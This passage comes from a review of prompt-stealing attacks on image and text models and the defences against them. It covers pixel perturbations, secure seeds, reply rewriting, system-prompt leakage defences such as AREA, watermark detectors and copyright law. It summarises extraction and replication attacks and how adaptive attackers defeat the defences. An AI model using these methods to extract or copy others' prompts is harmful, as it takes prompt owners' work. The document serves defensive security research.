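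At the paper's rental price of $1.79 per hour for a graphics card, the reported running times cost about $0.25 for PEZ, $0.54 for textual inversion and $2.19 for PH2P. All three are cheaper than buying an average prompt, so their text similarity of 0.20 or lower is a better reason than cost to dismiss them as ways of stealing prompts.

### A checklist by goal

The right floor, ceiling and comparison depend on the attacker's goal. Readers can use this table to check whether the evidence for a claimed success fits that goal.

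| Goal | Floor | Ceiling | Tool to beat | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt recovery | Common phrases guessed without seeing the output | The original wording | A general model asked for the prompt | Rare phrases from the original, especially those that change the output most |
| Functional copying | The same model without the prompt | The target prompt, run again on the same inputs | A general model's first guess at the prompt | Similar behaviour on inputs the attacker hasn't seen |
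| Template stealing | New subjects without the template's modifiers | The original template with the same new subjects | A general model's summary of the samples' style | Style similarity on new subjects |
| Image replication | Unrelated pictures | The original prompt with new seeds, if there is a prompt | The best of several descriptions by a general model | Human ratings, or an image score that the attack didn't optimise |

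## Protecting a prompt

A seller can't hide everything about a prompt, because customers want to see a sample picture or reply before they pay, and a thief can study it too. Most defences try to mislead the thief's software while keeping the output usable for people. Others help the owner detect a theft afterwards. Many defences do well in a first test but fail once the attacker retrains or switches tools, so tests against an attacker who adapts matter most.

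### Hiding the words of an image prompt

Several defences against prompt recovery make small changes to a picture's pixels that people hardly notice but that alter how a particular model processes the picture.

PromptShield, from Shen and colleagues, is designed to hide artists' names from PromptStealer. It removes the artists from the true list of modifiers, then adjusts the image's pixels over 100 steps until PromptStealer's classifier returns the shortened list. The overlap for artists' names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and people's ratings of the thief's pictures fell from 4.45 to 1.85 out of 5.

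However, the overlap for all modifiers rose from 0.43 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues suggest that the classifier predicts the other modifiers better once the artists are gone. A simpler explanation is that PromptShield steers the classifier towards the prompt's other modifiers, in effect encoding them in the image. A seller who used it would hide the artists but reveal most of the other modifiers.

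A second version, which uses a different optimisation method, avoids this problem. It cut the overall overlap to 0.21, but its mean squared change to the pixels was 0.08, compared with 0.0007 for the first version. Shen and colleagues call both changes invisible, but this is harder to believe of the second, which is more than 100 times as large.

PromptShield also needs the weights of the attacker's classifier, which a seller would rarely have. Changes designed to mislead CLIP Interrogator did little against PromptStealer. When the attacker retrained PromptStealer on protected pictures and their true modifiers, the human rating recovered to 4.05. CLIP image similarity rose only from 0.71 to 0.73, so the estimate of how much protection was left depends on the measure used.

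*Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests a similar defence, PromptGuard, against Prometheus. PromptGuard changes the picture so that its embeddings in the attacker's captioning and phrase-ranking models no longer resemble the originals. This reduced Prometheus's success rate from 62.5 to 27.8 percent, but the rate rose to 67.9 percent when the attacker switched to a larger version of the same captioning model.

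Deng and colleagues tried to protect only the most valuable modifiers. Their defence, TokenGuard, first discards the most common 10 percent, which a thief could guess anyway. It ranks the rest by how much each one contributes to the picture's style, and then changes the pixels to reduce

loss = Σₖ cₖ × (−log(1 − fₖ))

where fₖ is the classifier's confidence that modifier k is present and cₖ is that modifier's share of the total contribution. Suppose "syd mead" has a share of 0.8 and "backlit" 0.2, and the classifier is 90 percent confident of both. Lowering its confidence in "syd mead" to 50 percent reduces the loss by 1.29, while doing the same for "backlit" reduces it by only 0.32. The defence therefore concentrates on the artist.

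This version requires access to the classifier. For sellers without access, Deng and colleagues designed another version. It generates a picture from the prompt without the valuable modifiers, then moves the original picture's compressed form slightly towards that of the new picture.

When TokenGuard had access to the classifier, it reduced PromptStealer's text similarity on the valuable modifiers from 0.16 to 0.01. But 0.16 was already very low, so there was little theft left to prevent. The whole-prompt score only fell from 0.62 to 0.58. Without access, TokenGuard reduced the score for valuable modifiers to 0.13 and left the whole-prompt score at 0.62. Deng and colleagues think attackers recover much of the protected meaning from other modifiers that overlap with it.

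The table shows how each defence did before and after the attacker adapted.

| Defence | Attack and measure | No defence | Defence | Defence, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | PromptStealer, human rating out of 5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 4.05 |
| PromptGuard | Prometheus, success rate | 62.5% | 27.8% | 67.9% |
| TokenGuard | PromptThief, image similarity | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The PromptGuard results need some caution because the undefended test used 24 prompts, and neither 27.8 nor 67.9 percent is a possible share of 24. The rates may come from different sets of prompts, so the defence probably didn't make the attack stronger, even though the last figure seems to imply that it did.

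### Making the seed harder to find

SeedSnitch works because many image tools use 32-bit seeds, which allow only about 4.3 billion possible starting points. Mächtle and colleagues recommend 256-bit seeds and a cryptographic random number generator, such as ChaCha20. Each extra bit doubles the number of seeds to search. SeedSnitch can search all 32-bit seeds in 140 minutes, but searching all 64-bit seeds at that speed would take about 1.1 million years on the same processors.

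ChaCha20 takes about eight times as long to produce the noise, but this step accounts for at most 0.037 percent of the time needed to make a picture, so the change would add less than 0.3 percent to the total. PyTorch already has an extension for secure random numbers, but it doesn't solve the problem. One of its modes doesn't let users set a seed, which they need to repeat a picture, and the other still uses a 32-bit seed.

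When Mächtle and colleagues reported the weakness, Hugging Face acknowledged it but planned no immediate change. Easy Diffusion's developers discussed it with the researchers, and the other projects hadn't replied by the time the paper appeared.

A larger range also doesn't protect pictures that are already published, or users who choose a seed that is easy to guess. Some of the CivitAI pictures had seeds below 512, which their makers had probably typed in. Uploads to the site can include the seed and even the prompt in their public metadata, so a seller should check the metadata before posting.

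A secure seed would mainly prevent a thief from confirming a guess by reproducing the picture exactly. Mächtle and colleagues claim that their countermeasures make prompt stealing by optimisation ineffective, but PromptPirate did only slightly worse with the wrong seed, and Prometheus and PromptThief don't use the seed at all.

### Disguising a text prompt in the reply

To keep a reply from revealing their prompt, a user can ask the model to be less revealing or have another model rewrite the reply. The table shows how well three such defences worked against the attack that classifies a prompt from a single ChatGPT reply. Utility is the similarity between the protected reply and the original.

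| Defence | Similarity of recovered prompt | Similarity of its answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.768 | 1 |
| An added instruction not to reveal the prompt | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.723 |
| A rewrite by ChatGPT, told about the attack | 0.664 | 0.486 | 0.813 |
| An ordinary rewrite by ChatGPT | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.980 |

The ordinary rewrite kept the reply almost unchanged but gave little protection. On another dataset, with replies from a Llama model, it raised the recovered prompt's similarity to the original from 0.712 to 0.731. The other two defences protected the prompt better but changed the reply more. Similarity between replies is only a rough measure of utility, because a reply can stay similar while losing the one fact the user wanted.

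None of these tests let the attacker train on protected replies. An attacker who knew about the defence could generate such replies from known prompts and retrain the classifiers on them, as the adaptive attackers did with protected pictures.

A provider can protect prompts more reliably by not returning next-token probabilities, since the strongest inverters depend on them. However, customers who use the probabilities for other purposes would lose access to them, and the change doesn't affect methods that need only text.

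### Stopping an app from disclosing its system prompt

Yang and colleagues, who found that 89 percent of live apps disclosed their system prompts, also tested seven defences in June 2026. Their benchmark, LeakBench, has 50 system prompts for realistic tasks. They sent 200 attack queries to each of three open models, along with about 100 ordinary queries per system prompt to check whether the app still worked. A language model scored leakage and the quality of the ordinary replies from 1 to 10.

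Four of the defences add text to the system prompt, such as random text or a fake prompt. PromptKeeper checks each reply for signs of a leak and suppresses suspicious ones. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written prompt with learned numbers that have a similar effect on the model, so the model has no text to copy. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including AREA, the researchers' own defence.

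| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Reply quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four ways of adding text | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

The comparison doesn't include an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the added text helped. In a separate test, undefended prompts had leakage scores of 6.09 to 7.54, which suggests that the added text helped very little.

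PromptKeeper lowered the quality of replies because it relies on an app's normal replies being statistically similar. Real apps answer open-ended questions, so many harmless replies look unusual and trigger false alarms. PromptObfuscation and SysVec protect a prompt's wording much better, but they learn its effect from a limited set of examples. A long system prompt can contain rules that those examples never test, and the learned version may lose them.

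AREA keeps the original prompt and adds an instruction not to reveal it, followed by a short series of learned numbers. Yang and colleagues designed it after examining why written instructions fail. In successful attacks, the model gave much more attention to the attacker's message than to the defensive instruction, from the first token of its reply. The learned numbers shift attention back to the instruction. Training also rewards the model for refusing attack queries and penalises changes to its replies to ordinary queries.

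Preparing AREA takes about nine minutes per prompt on one graphics card, but it requires the model's weights. A platform that runs its own model can use it, but a developer building an app on another company's closed model usually can't.

AREA did well against four kinds of query designed to get around it, with leakage scores of 1.00 to 1.34. In a harsher test, the attacker revised the queries over many rounds and kept those whose replies were closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt had reached about 0.67. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way because they don't have the real prompt. Most of the leaks were paraphrases, which would do little to prove the exact wording but could still help someone copy the app.

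Since no defence is certain to keep a system prompt hidden, developers shouldn't put anything in it that would cause serious harm if it leaked. For example, they can keep access keys on a server, where the app can use them without giving them to the model.

### Making a prompt's behaviour harder to copy

The system-prompt defences block requests for disclosure, but a rival can also copy an app from its ordinary replies. LeakBench didn't test this kind of copying. AREA is unlikely to prevent it, since its training specifically preserves the ordinary replies that output2prompt and PRSA use as evidence.

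A seller of text prompts can protect them by hiding part of the sample output. Replacing half of its words with asterisks reduced PRSA's similarity scores for meaning and syntax by more than 20 percent, but hardly changed the scores for overall structure. The sample became difficult to read once more than 30 percent of the words were missing, so that much protection would make it less useful as an advertisement. The test also didn't include attackers who first use a model to fill in the missing words.

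App owners can limit free queries, though this may not stop a determined rival. The attacks on agent skills needed about 30 to 160 queries, which a paying customer might send.

### Why hiding the words doesn't protect the picture

Image replication needs only the published picture, so even a perfect defence against prompt recovery could leave that picture as easy to replicate as before.

Invisible changes to the pixels have another weakness. The picture must still look normal to customers, so a thief can look at it and describe by hand whatever the software gets wrong.

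Visible changes to a picture can make replication harder by reducing what the thief sees. The Prometheus paper tested three such changes on marketplace pictures. Success again means a text similarity above 0.8.

| Change to the sample picture | Image similarity | Text similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.799 | 62.5% |
| Random noise | 0.887 | 0.795 | 58.3% |
| Puzzle-piece overlay | 0.882 | 0.799 | 61.1% |
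| Repeated text watermark | 0.829 | 0.788 | 41.7% |

The watermark had the largest effect, but the drop in the success rate overstates it. Average text similarity fell by only 0.011, which was enough to push several prompts below the threshold. Image similarity is more relevant to replication, and it fell from 0.901 to 0.829, which is still a fairly close match. A real thief might also try to remove the watermark first, which the attacker in this test didn't do.

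PromptBase introduced a watermark editor for sellers after Shen and colleagues reported their attack. Watermarks make a sample image less attractive to buyers, but they are still a reasonable precaution. A seller can add one without knowing anything about the attacker's model, and it also discourages people from reusing the image itself.

### Tracing a stolen prompt

Deng and colleagues also propose a way to detect stolen image prompts. They train a small detector to recognise the visual features that go with the prompt's valuable modifiers. If a suspect's picture has those features, the detector flags it as possible evidence that the suspect stole the prompt. The researchers call this method a watermark, although it doesn't add a mark to the picture.

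The detector was right 95 percent of the time on pictures made from prompts stolen by PromptStealer, and 89 percent of the time for PromptThief. JPEG compression and brightness changes made little difference, but cropping lowered the PromptThief figure to 77 percent.

Deng and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the method is reliable even against adaptive attackers. When they trained PromptThief to avoid detection, the detector's accuracy fell from 89 to 71 percent, and to 61 percent with a stronger penalty for being caught. Random guessing would be right about half the time if both answers were equally common. They describe the adapted attack as still strong but report only the detector's accuracy, so it is unclear how much quality the attacker gave up to avoid detection.

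The two defences also interfere with each other. When Deng and colleagues applied TokenGuard's pixel changes, the detector's accuracy fell to 39 percent for PromptStealer and 57 percent for PromptThief.

Deng and colleagues give two mathematical guarantees for the detector, and both are weaker than they appear. The first limits how often the detector flags an innocent picture. If it makes no false alarms on 100 innocent test pictures, the formula gives a true false-alarm rate of at most 2.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But they count all the test pictures in the formula, including those that should trigger the detector. Adding 100 of those would lower the limit to 1.3 percent without any new evidence about innocent pictures.

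The second guarantee is about how far an attacker must change a picture's features to escape detection. The detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the proof covers only changes of at least 0.5 in that score. If the cutoff is 0.5, a picture that scores 0.6 needs a change of just over 0.1 to escape. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out escapes that need a smaller change in score.

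A detector can also produce a false match without making an error, because two people can independently use the same artist's name and the detector can't tell copying from coincidence. Even at a false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent, the detector would flag 260 of 10,000 innocent pictures. An investigator could use a match as a reason to look further, for instance at whether the suspect's prompt shares rare phrases with the original.

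One watermark for text prompts adds triggers that should leave a statistical pattern in the outputs. In a test on six categories of marketplace prompts, the pattern didn't appear in outputs from PRSA's successful copies. PRSA reproduces what a prompt does in different words, so its copies don't keep the triggers. Such a watermark may detect reuse of the original text, but it is poor protection against a reworded prompt that does the same thing.

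### What the law protects

Prompt marketplaces try to protect sellers through their terms. Shen and colleagues note that PromptBase and PromptSea describe prompts as the property of the people who wrote them, and conclude that prompt stealing infringes intellectual property rights. The terms can bind the sites' users, but they can't establish infringement alone, because whether a prompt has copyright depends on the law and on the prompt.

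In the United States, copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. A claim is therefore easier to argue when someone recovers a long, original prompt exactly than when they make a functional copy in different words. A short list of common modifiers is a weak candidate for protection, and copyright doesn't protect a general style or method.

Copyright in the generated picture is separate from copyright in the prompt. In 2023 the US Copyright Office held that more than 600 rounds of prompting weren't enough human authorship to register an AI-generated artwork. Its January 2025 report on copyright and AI similarly concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Someone who adds their own drawing or substantial editing may have rights in those parts.

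A seller whose picture came only from a text prompt may have no US copyright to enforce against a replica. A photographer is in a stronger position because photographs are normally copyrighted, but a replica that copies only a photograph's subject or general style may not infringe that copyright.
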